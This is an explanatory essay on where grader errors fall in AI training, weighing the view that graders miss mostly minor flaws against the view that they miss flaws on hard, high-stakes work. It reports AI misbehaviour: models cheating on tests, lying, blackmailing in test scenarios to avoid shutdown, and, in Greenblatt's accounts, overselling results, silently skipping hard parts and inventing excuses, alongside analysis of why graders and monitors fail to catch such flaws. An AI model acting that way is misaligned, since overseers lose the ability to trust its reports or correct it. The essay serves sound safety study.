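# Whether grader errors fall on minor details or on the hardest, most consequential tasks

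## What grader errors are and why their location matters

AI companies train their models partly by scoring what the models produce. A model answers a question or writes a program, a grader scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. The grader can be a person, another AI model, a suite of software tests or an answer key. The model being trained is called the policy.

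Every grader makes mistakes, but people disagree about where those mistakes fall. Some think graders mostly miss minor flaws, since gross failures tend to be easy to see. Others think the missed flaws are concentrated in high-stakes work that is hard to check. An overall error rate cannot show which view is right, because two graders can miss the same share of flaws but let through very different amounts of harm.

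### How a policy learns from scores

The older of the two main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) breaks it into three steps. Developers collect people's ratings of model outputs, often as a choice between two answers. They train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those ratings. Then they adjust the policy to raise the predicted rating, often with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Mistakes in the human ratings pass into the reward model, which adds some of its own, and developers then train the policy on the flawed predictions.

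For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe the usual procedure. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each answer with its group:

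advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes eight answers and the checker accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely; as Gupta and Joshi put it, it amplifies whatever the checker accepts. If one of the two accepted answers is wrong, it gets the same +1.73 as the right one.

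### Kinds of grader and kinds of error

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, sorts graders into code-based, model-based and human. Code-based graders compare text, run tests or inspect the final state of a system. For example, they might check whether a flight reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the AI agent reported. They are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject a valid answer that takes an unexpected form. A model-based grader is an AI model that judges the output, usually against a list of criteria. It can handle open-ended work, but its verdicts vary from run to run and developers have to calibrate it against human judgments. Human experts provide the standard for that calibration, but they are slow and expensive.

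Any grader can make two kinds of error. In a false rejection, the grader fails a correct output. A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test after it found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen. In a false acceptance, the grader passes an output that is wrong or flawed, as when a program passes every available test but breaks on inputs the tests leave out. People make this error too. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which human raters watched flat images of a robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the raters' viewpoint and the object, which looked the same on a screen as reaching for it.

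The miss rate is the share of flawed outputs that the grader accepts. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted outputs that are flawed. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed and the grader accepts 20 of them along with all 900 good ones, the miss rate is 20%, but only about 2% of the accepted outputs are flawed.

Whether a grader errs more by accepting or by rejecting depends on what it checks and who built it. Gupta and Joshi find that rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting, while AI judges more often err by accepting, with exceptions on both sides. False acceptances reward bad work. False rejections slow learning by withholding reward from good work, and they can also distort what the policy learns. In one experiment, a policy began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected correct answers in English.

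How much grader errors matter depends on whether they follow a pattern. In the simplest case, the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. If the miss rate is *a* and the false-rejection rate is *b*, a wrong output earns *a* on average and a correct one earns 1 − *b*, so correct work keeps a lead of 1 − *a* − *b*. With a miss rate of 20% and a false-rejection rate of 10%, the lead is 0.7, compared with 1 under a perfect grader. The policy still learns to favor correct outputs, but more slowly, and under a fixed training budget it may also end up somewhat less accurate. Gupta and Joshi contrast these random errors with errors tied to some feature of the output, which a policy can learn to trigger. Much of the dispute over grader errors is about how far real errors depart from the random case, and in which direction.

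### Difficulty, severity and stakes

Arguments about "hard" tasks and "bad" errors tend to confuse four quantities. Two of these are solving difficulty, which is how rarely solvers succeed at a task, and checking difficulty, which is how much skill, time or information it takes to tell a correct output from a wrong one.

How hard a task is to do often differs from how hard it is to check. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some ideas take longer to test than to propose. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gives a software example, in which code is fairly easy to write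 but needs a full security audit or formal proof to show that it has no vulnerabilities.

How hard an answer is to check also depends on what the grader has available. Wei points out that a competition math problem becomes trivial to check once someone has prepared an answer key, although the key makes the problem no easier to solve.

Still, how hard a task is to solve is related to how hard its answers are to check. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), models judged answers more accurately on tasks that models solved more often. Sudoku and some logic puzzles, though, are slow to solve but quick to check. For other tasks, such as recalling a fact, checking takes essentially the same knowledge as answering. Solving difficulty is therefore relevant to grader error, but whether it can stand in for checking difficulty depends on the task.

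Severity is how far a flaw defeats the purpose of the output, from cosmetic to fatal. An ordinary error count doesn't measure it. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored the answers of 21 openly available models to 10,000 factual questions on a scale from 0 (correct) to 4 (outright fabrication). Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, had the same error rate, 58.6%. But according to Wang's fitted slopes, in the upper part of the scale, errors became about 13 times rarer with each added point of severity for Ministral and only about 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because the ranking of models changed a good deal when the study used a coarser scale. They also describe errors that models make, which may differ from the errors that graders miss.

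Stakes are how much harm results if someone accepts a flawed output and uses it. A payroll program that adds up wages wrongly has a fatal flaw whether it is a student's exercise or a large employer's system, but people go unpaid only if the employer uses it. Some evaluations try to include stakes in the score. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a safety test for AI systems that assess cancer-treatment recommendations, gives its heaviest weight (0.30) to endorsing a therapy that the evidence does not support, and 0.20 to failing to notice missing information.

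Two tasks show how much the four can diverge. One is a very hard competition problem with a known numerical answer, set as practice. The other is a two-page memo advising a health ministry on whether to close a rural hospital, whose author has badly underestimated how long patients would take to reach the next one.

| | Competition problem | Hospital memo |
|---|---|---|
| Solving difficulty | High: few solvers get it right | Looks low: a fluent memo takes minutes |
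| Checking difficulty | Almost none: compare two numbers | High: needs travel times, admission records and local knowledge |
| Severity of the flaw | Fatal: the answer is wrong | Fatal: the correct figure reverses the advice |
| Stakes | Close to zero | Possibly lives |

The memo is harder to write than it looks. Finding out how often authors get such memos right would require checking them properly, which is difficult. A misspelt name in the same memo would matter very little, however important the document. A grader's good record on competition problems, even extremely hard ones, is weak evidence of how well it would grade the memo.

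### The same error rate, forty times the loss

A little algebra makes the disagreement precise. Take only the flawed outputs. Give each one its stakes, and let "miss" be 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader catches it. The average loss per flawed output is then

E[stakes × miss] = E[stakes] × E[miss] + Cov(stakes, miss)

where E means the average and Cov the covariance, which is positive when the grader tends to miss the costlier flaws and negative when it tends to catch them. On the optimistic view the covariance is negative or close to zero. On the pessimistic view it is large and positive. Multiplying the average loss by the number of flawed outputs gives the stake-weighted loss, the total cost of the accepted flaws.

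Suppose a policy produces 1,000 outputs. Ninety have one minor flaw each, which does 1 unit of harm if missed, and ten have one serious flaw each, which does 100. Grader A misses 20 minor flaws and no serious ones, for a total harm of 20. Grader B misses 12 minor flaws and 8 serious ones, for a total harm of 12 + 800 = 812. Both miss 20 of the 100 flaws, so they score the same on the usual measure.

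If misses were unrelated to stakes, a 20% miss rate would let through 18 minor flaws and 2 serious ones on average, for an expected loss of 218, or 2.18 per flawed output. The formula gives the same figure, since average stakes are (90 × 1 + 10 × 100) / 100 = 10.9, and 10.9 × 0.2 = 2.18. Grader A's actual loss is 0.20 per flawed output, so its covariance is 0.20 − 2.18 = −1.98. Grader B's is 8.12, so its covariance is 8.12 − 2.18 = +5.94.

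Of the 20 flaws that grader B misses, 12 are minor. By count, then, both graders miss mostly minor flaws, yet grader B's misses still cause a loss of 812 units. Even in the neutral case, where nine in ten missed flaws are minor, the serious ones account for 200 of the 218 units lost. The optimistic claim is therefore reassuring only if it means that graders catch serious flaws at a clearly higher rate than minor ones.

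Even a weak correlation between stakes and misses can do damage. Grader B misses 80% of serious flaws and 13% of minor ones, which gives a correlation of only 0.5. A correlation of 0.1 would already raise the expected loss from 218 to about 337, because the stakes vary so widely, with flaws in a few outputs doing a hundred times as much harm as flaws in the others. If every flaw did the same harm, the covariance would be zero wherever the misses fell. Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes a related situation, in which developers can concentrate on average performance because no single decision matters much and they can retrain a misbehaving system before anything irreversible happens. The factor of 100 here is only an illustration, and how widely stakes vary in real use is an empirical question.

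The formula omits the harm from false rejections and the number of flawed outputs the policy produces. It also describes a fixed batch of work, whereas a policy in training changes in response to the grader's mistakes.

### What errors teach

Suppose two policies are equally capable, but one tries to do each task as its developers intended and the other tries to get the highest score. Where the grader is right, the best way to score well is to do the task well, so both policies behave alike and earn the same reward. Any difference in reward must come from the grader's errors. If the grader is right on 980 of 1,000 tasks and rewards a falsehood it mistakes for the truth on the other 20, the first policy earns 980 points and the second earns 1,000, so all the training pressure away from honesty comes from those 20 tasks.

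In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra (2022) imagines a future model called Alex that understands its own training well. Cotra argues that when evaluators are mistaken and Alex knows better, telling them what they already believe earns more reward than telling them the truth. Honesty can at best earn equal reward overall, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could see that deceit would earn more. Even then, equal rewards would not determine which kind of policy training produces, and Cotra suspects it would more often be one aimed at what evaluators will reward.

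A false acceptance pulls the policy away from honest work only where honest work would score lower, perhaps because the task is beyond the policy's ability or because the true answer is unwelcome. If an honest attempt would pass anyway, a flawed one that also passes gets no extra reward. A lax grader may therefore do little harm to a capable policy on easy tasks, but on tasks the policy usually fails, the same laxity rewards faking more than honest work. The location of errors thus matters in training even if no one ever uses the output.

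Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, agree that a model which aims only to pass correct tests will get less reward than one that also passes the erroneous ones. But they count reward as one of several influences on what a policy becomes. Habits from earlier training also matter, and many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the tricks that would have increased their reward.

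A policy can also learn to exploit a particular grader error without developing a general aim of scoring well. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* separates reward-seeking, where the model chooses actions because it expects them to bring high reward, from rote habits such as writing in the answer that a faulty test expects. Which one develops may depend on how widely the errors are scattered. On Mallen and Shlegeris's account, a policy trained with only a few kinds of grader can rely on a separate habit for each, while one that keeps encountering new kinds gains more from a general aim of scoring well. Errors on trivial tasks do little direct harm, but if there are enough different ones, they could still favour a policy with that general aim. Cotra worries mainly about how such a policy would behave later, when more depends on it.

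None of this is visible in the scores. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a simplified case in which the grader accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. Reward then depends only on the share of outputs the grader accepts. Suppose that share rises from 60% to 70% during training, while the proportion of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. Reward goes up, but the share of all outputs that are correct falls from 54% to 49%. Moya and colleagues prove that, without another source of information about correctness, no monitor can detect this decline from the training record, even with full access to the policy's parameters, because the record would look the same if every accepted output were correct.

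Finding the flaws a grader missed requires an outside check. Researchers can audit accepted outputs with a more reliable judge, or plant errors in outputs and see whether the grader catches them. Either method can give a miss rate, but calculating the covariance also requires an estimate of how much harm each flaw would have caused, which the grader's verdicts don't provide.

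## The case that evaluators miss mostly minor flaws

No one seems to have set out the whole optimistic case in one place. Its parts are spread across essays about whether people can supervise AI systems at all, and those essays seldom discuss which flaws a supervisor would miss. Together, the parts form an argument that checking work is easier than doing it, that large flaws are easier to notice than small ones, and that people check more carefully when more is at stake. Researchers have defended the first claim at length. The other two are partly reconstructed from remarks made for other purposes.

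### Checking is easier than doing

The best-known defence of this view is Jan Leike's *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Leike, then at OpenAI, describes a plan to have AI systems do safety research while people focus on judging the results. The plan saves effort only if judging research is much easier than doing it, and Leike thinks this is roughly true in most fields.

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that for many problems a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but can't quickly find one. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers spend far less time evaluating their staff than the staff spend working. Leike argues that if those evaluations carried no information, promotions and firings would be essentially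 random, and companies that didn't evaluate their staff would do better than companies that did.

His most quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet separate committees judging the same papers reached the same decision 77% of the time.

However, two committees can agree on a paper and both be wrong. If an author invented the data and no reviewer reran the experiment, both committees might accept the paper, and it would count towards the 77%. Some of the agreement is also due to chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of submissions would agree on 62.5% of them, mostly by both rejecting the same papers. With the same acceptance rate and 77% agreement, each committee would reject 46% of the papers that the other accepted.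 Leike also cites 94% agreement on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight. This would support the optimistic view if it means that committees rarely disagree about the best work. But top ratings are rare, and if the figure covers all submissions, two committees that each gave such a rating to a random 3% would also reach 94%. Leike claims only that the reviews contain meaningful signal, and he leaves open whether the accepted papers advance knowledge. The experiment supports his claim, but it gives no information about the flaws that both committees missed.

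Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Tasks suit training best when people agree on what a good solution is and when a check takes seconds, can run on many solutions at once, gives results that closely match their real quality, and can rank them instead of only passing or failing them. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side one. Mathematics with computer-checked proofs meets most of the same conditions.

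An optimist can infer more from this than Wei does. If AI improves fastest on tasks that can be checked reliably, it will be most capable and most worth using where graders miss least, and people should have less reason to rely on it where graders are poor. But a model trained on a poor grader may still get better at looking competent, so people could come to rely on it anyway.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disputes the general principle that checking is easier than solving in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP, if true, would show only that checking is easier than solving for problems already selected for being easy to check. His counterexample is computer programs that eventually stop. Anyone can write one, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program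 will stop. Wentworth suspects that everyday experience misleads people through a similar selection effect. People tend to delegate work whose results they can judge, so when they think about delegation, they remember cases where checking was easy.

Commenters on the post replied that someone who delegates work can reject a program that is too convoluted to follow and ask for one that obviously stops. A dishonest programmer could still write code that looks simple and hides a trap, but a second AI system could look for the trap, and confirming a flaw is much easier than finding it. One commenter had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

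This reply shows how a grader with help could catch more flaws, but as another commenter objected, confirming every flaw that an assistant reports does not show that none remain. Wentworth added that people would mostly fail to notice real flaws that they could not confirm even when told about them, so the apparent rarity of such flaws is weak evidence that they are rare. Software partly avoids this problem, because someone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in.

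Leike's argument also relies on AI assistance for evaluators. OpenAI had trained models to critique other models' answers, and people using the critiques found 50% more flaws than people working alone. He calls this result surprisingly strong, though he wonders whether the unaided people had been careless. He accepts several exceptions to his principle. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would miss it. If reviewers won't run a piece of code because it might be dangerous, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding its flaws. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said more narrowly that the principle is true "for a lot of tasks that we care about".

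He thinks safety research is easier to judge than to do. Otherwise, he argues, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and human research would be in trouble too. But the same essay says that safety researchers largely disagree about whether any piece of conceptual work is real progress, which counts against his view for at least that part of the field.

Even if checking work is easier than doing it for almost every task, graders would miss relatively few flaws, but those few could still be the worst ones. To show that the missed flaws are mostly minor, an optimist needs a reason to think severe flaws are easier to catch.

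### Large flaws are easier to notice

One reason is that a large flaw usually conflicts with more of the evidence. If the hospital memo puts the journey to the next hospital at 20 minutes when it takes an hour, the figure contradicts maps, ambulance records and the memory of anyone who has driven there. If the memo gives 58 minutes, nothing contradicts it clearly enough for anyone to object. Someone who checks a few facts at random is therefore more likely to notice the larger error. But a slip as small as a missing "not" can still be severe, because it can reverse a recommendation.

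People can also find flaws by using the work. In one case from OpenAI's alignment blog, an assistant cited out-of-date sources and misinformed a user about an earthquake. The user questioned the answer, and an AI judge flagged the error, using the user's pushback as part of the evidence. In another conversation, an assistant repeatedly helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry. The judge flagged that too, but the user had little reason to complain because they were getting the help they had asked for. User complaints are most useful for finding flaws that hurt the user and that the user can recognize.

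Some researchers argue that errors in learned reward models are close to harmless because human feedback can correct them. When a reward model gives high scores to something people dislike, the policy learns to produce more of it. Human raters then mark down samples of that output, and the reward model learns from their ratings. The reward model only needs to be accurate on outputs that the current policy tends to produce. A policy does not need to be very capable to exploit a reward model, so such failures should appear early, and companies have commercial reasons to fix them. If the corrections never catch up, the policy moves from one exploit to the next and ends up useless, but probably not dangerous.

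That argument applies only where the reward model's scores differ from those its human raters would give. If an output fools the raters, more ratings will not correct the error and may reinforce it. Critics also doubt that developers can collect human judgments quickly enough to stay ahead of the exploits, especially on tasks too complex for people to judge.

A broader argument is that AI developers can recover from repeated failures, just as engineers learn from a fallen bridge and build the next one differently. On this view, a serious flaw may get past a grader, but it will cause a visible failure that people survive, and developers will correct the cause before the next model.

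Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) gives the best evidence that developers do work this way. Leike describes bad behaviour in models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on software tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic measures this kind of behaviour with an AI auditor that tries to provoke it in a range of scenarios and a separate AI judge that scores the result. Successive Claude models did much better on this measure between May and November 2025. Leike credits fairly simple fixes, such as adding training examples aimed at the problem. He reports that harmful actions by models working as agents, a category Anthropic had targeted, fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

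*Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* goes further and argues that models are turning out to want roughly what people intend, on the grounds that today's AIs are "really nice and somewhat naive".

Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well behaved, but finds this less reassuring. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he points out that the failures so far were easy to find. The models wrote their bad intentions into their visible reasoning, hid them poorly, and misbehaved in scenarios that researchers had staged. A system smarter than its overseers could do things too complex for them to follow, with problems too subtle to catch. Leike acknowledged similar limits to his evidence in January 2026, when he described the work as still "on easy mode" because people could read and understand what models produced. He also reported little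 progress on supervising hard tasks without clear-cut answers, despite months of trying. The record of discovered flaws shows that developers can fix serious flaws once they find them, but it cannot show how many more remain undiscovered. Wentworth's point about remembered cases also applies to this record.

Consumer products provide some evidence from outside AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth says that if he researched almost anything in his house, such as his fridge, he would find it bad in ways he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Since buyers do not notice these defects, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. An optimist can accept much of this. Buyers would return a fridge that did not cool, so the defects that remain after years of use tend to be ones they can tolerate.

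Nutritional supplements, one of the exceptions Leike lists, are harder to reconcile with this view. Some contain less of the active ingredient than advertised, and some are contaminated. Detecting either problem takes laboratory equipment, so most buyers can only judge the pills by how they feel after taking them. Leike also discusses a hypothetical AI that designs a drug but cannot explain how it works. Human trials would reveal side effects that appear quickly but could miss those that appear very slowly, even if they were severe.

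A failure can also be obvious while its cause stays hidden, and developers learn from failures only when they can connect the damage to the output that caused it. Wentworth imagines a hundred workers building an expensive product that fails if any of them makes a mistake, with no chance to test the whole product repeatedly. When it launches and fails, a worker who made one connector cannot tell whether the connector was to blame, and tracing the fault would be a costly project in itself.

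### People check more when more is at stake

Leike comes closest to this claim when he writes that safety research done by AI needs "more intense scrutiny", because its results would shape the next generation of AI systems and so could give an AI a way to gain power over people. He is giving advice about one kind of work. The general claim that people do check more carefully as the stakes rise is a reconstruction, though ordinary life offers plenty of support for it. For example, a company reads a merger contract more closely than a routine document.

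A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose a checker costs *c* per hour, and every hour of checking removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of a miss, so that after *h* hours the miss rate is e^(−kh). The number *k* is larger when the work is easier to check. Let *L* be the expected loss if nobody checks at all. Someone who pays for both the checking and the losses will choose *h* to minimize

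L × e^(−kh) + c × h

The best stopping point comes when another hour would cost as much as it saves. Provided the stakes are high enough to justify any checking, that gives

miss rate = c / (k × L)

The miss rate falls in proportion as the stakes rise. Suppose a checker costs $100 an hour and halves the miss rate every hour. Work with $1,000 at stake gets about 2.8 hours of checking, which leaves a miss rate of 14%. Work with $100,000 at stake gets about 9.4 hours, which leaves a miss rate of 0.14%. The expected loss from missed flaws is about $144 in both cases. If real checking worked like this, high-stakes work would be no more dangerous than low-stakes work.

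Now suppose the $100,000 job is much harder to check, so that each hour removes only 1% of the remaining chance of a miss. The best plan is then to check for about 230 hours, which costs $23,000 and still leaves a 10% chance of a miss. That is hardly better than the 14% on the small job, although a hundred times as much is at stake. The argument from scrutiny therefore holds only if high-stakes work is not too much harder to check.

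It also assumes that the person deciding how much to check knows the stakes and bears the loss. If a ministry closes a hospital because of a bad memo, patients bear most of the loss. In training, the amount of checking is tied even less closely to the stakes. An automatic grader may score huge numbers of outputs the same way, and no patient suffers if it passes a bad practice memo. Extra scrutiny may come only when someone is about to use a real memo, after the policy has already learned from the automatic grader. Developers can reduce this mismatch by spending more on grading the tasks they expect to matter, and Leike wants people to keep evaluating capable systems after release.

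Leike's fallback is to reject whatever people cannot rigorously evaluate. Suppose an AI writes a program that works only if a certain number is prime, but gives no evidence that it is. An AI assistant can point out the gap, and people can then reject the program, even though it might have worked. This replaces some false acceptances with false rejections, which Leike admits could be a substantial drawback. The approach fails when reviewers wrongly think they understand something. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post thinks this is rare with a good reviewer, who will ask for an explanation of anything unclear. The commenter also thinks the remaining mistakes are bearable if the surrounding system can tolerate errors.

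Participants in the earlier discussion also debated how much error is tolerable. Wentworth wrote that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing a problem meant a death sentence. The reply was that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that threat either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. That standard is fair for deterring fraud or raising average quality, but it is too low when a single accepted flaw could do irreversible damage.

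### What the view predicts

If the optimistic case is right, miss rates should fall as severity and stakes rise, so the covariance between stakes and misses should be negative. The two declines have different causes, so one could occur without the other. Graders should catch severe flaws more often even when they spend the same effort on every output, which researchers can test by planting errors of different severity. Higher stakes should lower the miss rate only where graders know the stakes and can check more or better in response. In deployed systems, serious flaws should tend to surface soon after release, and flaws that stay hidden for years should mostly be minor.

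The decline also has to be steep. In the earlier example, the ten serious flaws could do 1,000 units of harm in total and the 90 minor ones could do 90. For minor flaws to account for most of the loss, the grader's miss rate for serious flaws would have to be less than 9% of its miss rate for minor ones. If it missed 20% of the minor flaws, it could miss no more than about 1.8% of the serious ones.

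## The case that errors gather on the hardest and most important work

Ajeya Cotra made an early version of this case in 2022. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical model, Alex, that trains on nearly everything a scientist might do at a computer, from mathematics puzzles to business advice. People decide how to score most of this work. Cotra argues that across so many demanding tasks, people are bound to misjudge some in a predictable direction and reward work that only looks good.

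Her examples are familiar human blind spots. People like quick fixes with delayed costs, such as diet pills and subprime loans. They spend too little to prevent rare disasters, and they are slow to act on harms spread thinly over many people, such as air pollution. If Alex managed a company's supply chain, it could earn praise for improving day-to-day efficiency while making the chain more vulnerable to a rare shortage.

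The supply chain change shows how a large flaw can be hard to notice, because reviewers will probably score the change before the flaw does any damage. Suppose the change saves $1 million a year but costs $100 million in a shortage that comes once in twenty years on average. It then loses an average of about $4 million a year, yet a manager who judges it on one year's results has a 95% chance of seeing only the savings.

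Cotra expects ordinary safety work to remove most everyday misbehaviour. But if the company hires more thoughtful evaluators, Alex, the model in her thought experiment, has a reason to learn what they overlook. This suggests that some costly flaws would get through, though the thought experiment can't show how many.

### Tasks that people judge badly

The most detailed version of the argument concerns the kind of work that Leike hopes to delegate. It comes from Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to show that the next generation of AI is safe. They argue that even if the agents are not trying to sabotage anything, the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

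Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, like proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. On a fuzzy task, reasonable experts may disagree about whether the result is any good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people can recognize a picture of a bus even though hardly anyone could write down exactly what makes it one. The problem lies with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also "systematically flawed". Adding more reviewers does not help if they all err in the same direction.

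One such task is inferring real behaviour from laboratory tests. Nobody can safely put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does, so researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can learn from them. Other such tasks are combining many uncertain results into one conclusion and choosing which lines of research deserve more effort.

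Human science has the same weakness. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction by experiment works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test, and that researchers can't rely on it at all when studying the safety of very capable AI. An overoptimistic assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

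### Why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find it harder to catch errors in AI research than in human research. Optimization pressure bears most directly on where errors fall. Human researchers want approval too, but developers train AI models to get it much more directly, so the remaining mistakes should be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

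In a made-up example, half of a policy's flaws are conspicuous and reviewers catch 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and reviewers catch only 10%. Reviewers miss 50% of the flaws overall, and 90% of the flaws they miss are subtle. If training then gives the policy's flaws the same mix as the missed ones, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, will miss 82% of them. The number of missed flaws may not rise, though, because the policy may be making fewer mistakes in total by then.

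The subtle flaws in this example need not be serious. Training favors whatever flaws reviewers overlook, and if those are mostly trivial, the flaws that remain will be too. The pessimistic conclusion holds only if there are tasks on which fatally flawed work can look as good as sound work, which is why so much of the argument depends on fuzzy tasks.

The other reasons have less to do with training on approval. AI agents may make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test what the researchers are looking for. That slip is obvious to anyone who reads the file name, but models can also pick up on much fainter clues that a reviewer would never check, such as signs of who wrote a text. Future safety arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow. Agents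 can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and a larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections between results.

The last reason is that research done by AIs is likely to be more correlated than research done by people. Human scientists have different educations and blind spots, but copies of one model share their training, so if one makes a certain mistake, many of the others probably will too. Agreement among many copies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent people. Human reviewers also share biases.

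### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues argue that this correlation can make a safety assessment wrong even when no single piece of evidence in it is wrong. They imagine that an AI agent has written ten papers, each giving some evidence that its successor is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If the papers are treated as independent, they make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten may rest on the same theory of how AI models behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten fail.

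Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Before reading the papers, a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that the successor is scheming. If the shared theory is right, a scheming model is half as likely as an honest one to produce each reassuring result. If the theory is wrong, both kinds of model are equally likely to produce it, so the result isn't evidence either way. Each paper correctly gives the theory a 20% chance of being wrong. Each result on its own is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 times as likely from a scheming model as from an honest one.

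The theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so the correct odds of scheming are 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2, or about 0.2 to 1, which is a 17% chance. Another thousand papers built on the same theory would barely change this. A reviewer who treats the papers as independent raises 0.6 to the tenth power and gets odds of about 0.006 to 1, or a 0.6% chance.

Every paper in this example is correct, so each would pass an honest check. The error is in the conclusion drawn from them, which the company uses to decide whether to release the system. An audit that planted errors in single papers could find that the reviewers caught them all, but it would not test whether they could combine the results.

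A reviewer who knew that all ten papers relied on one theory could easily correct for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about dependencies nobody has noticed, including some that link a group of papers even though no two of them seem related. Relying on a few key papers can reduce the problem, but then someone has to trust the agent's choice of papers. Many researchers hope to make supervision possible by splitting a hard question into easier ones that people can check, but this does not yet solve the problem either, because people still have to combine the answers.

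Their argument is about future research, and they concede that many errors in current AI work are fairly easy to catch. They cite several signs of the trend, including false but persuasive proofs, models that cheat more as tasks get harder, and a researcher's account of everyday work with AI agents.

### Overselling on large tasks

Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) draws mostly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often oversold their results, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks, on tasks outside ordinary software engineering, and where no program could easily check the result. The parts they skipped tended to be the trickier ones, where a quick look wouldn't easily show whether the work was done. Greenblatt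 guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks had rewarded models for leaving out steps where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning the omission.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several jobs at once and to make those jobs interruptible. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It did not make the jobs interruptible or test anything. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its summary, the model described the leftover code as a deliberate choice to keep the program compatible with earlier versions. A grader that relied on those tests would have accepted the work, although the main change he had requested was missing.

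A second AI model, told to review the work critically and to distrust the write-up, assessed simple cases reasonably well. In harder cases, reviewers sometimes believed write-ups that credited the first model with things it hadn't achieved, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Attempts that involved cheating achieved less but looked better, so reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. When a reviewer found missing work, the first model sometimes blamed time constraints that did not exist, and reviewers often accepted this excuse. Measures that Greenblatt designed for his own projects solved about 80% of one problem and half of another.

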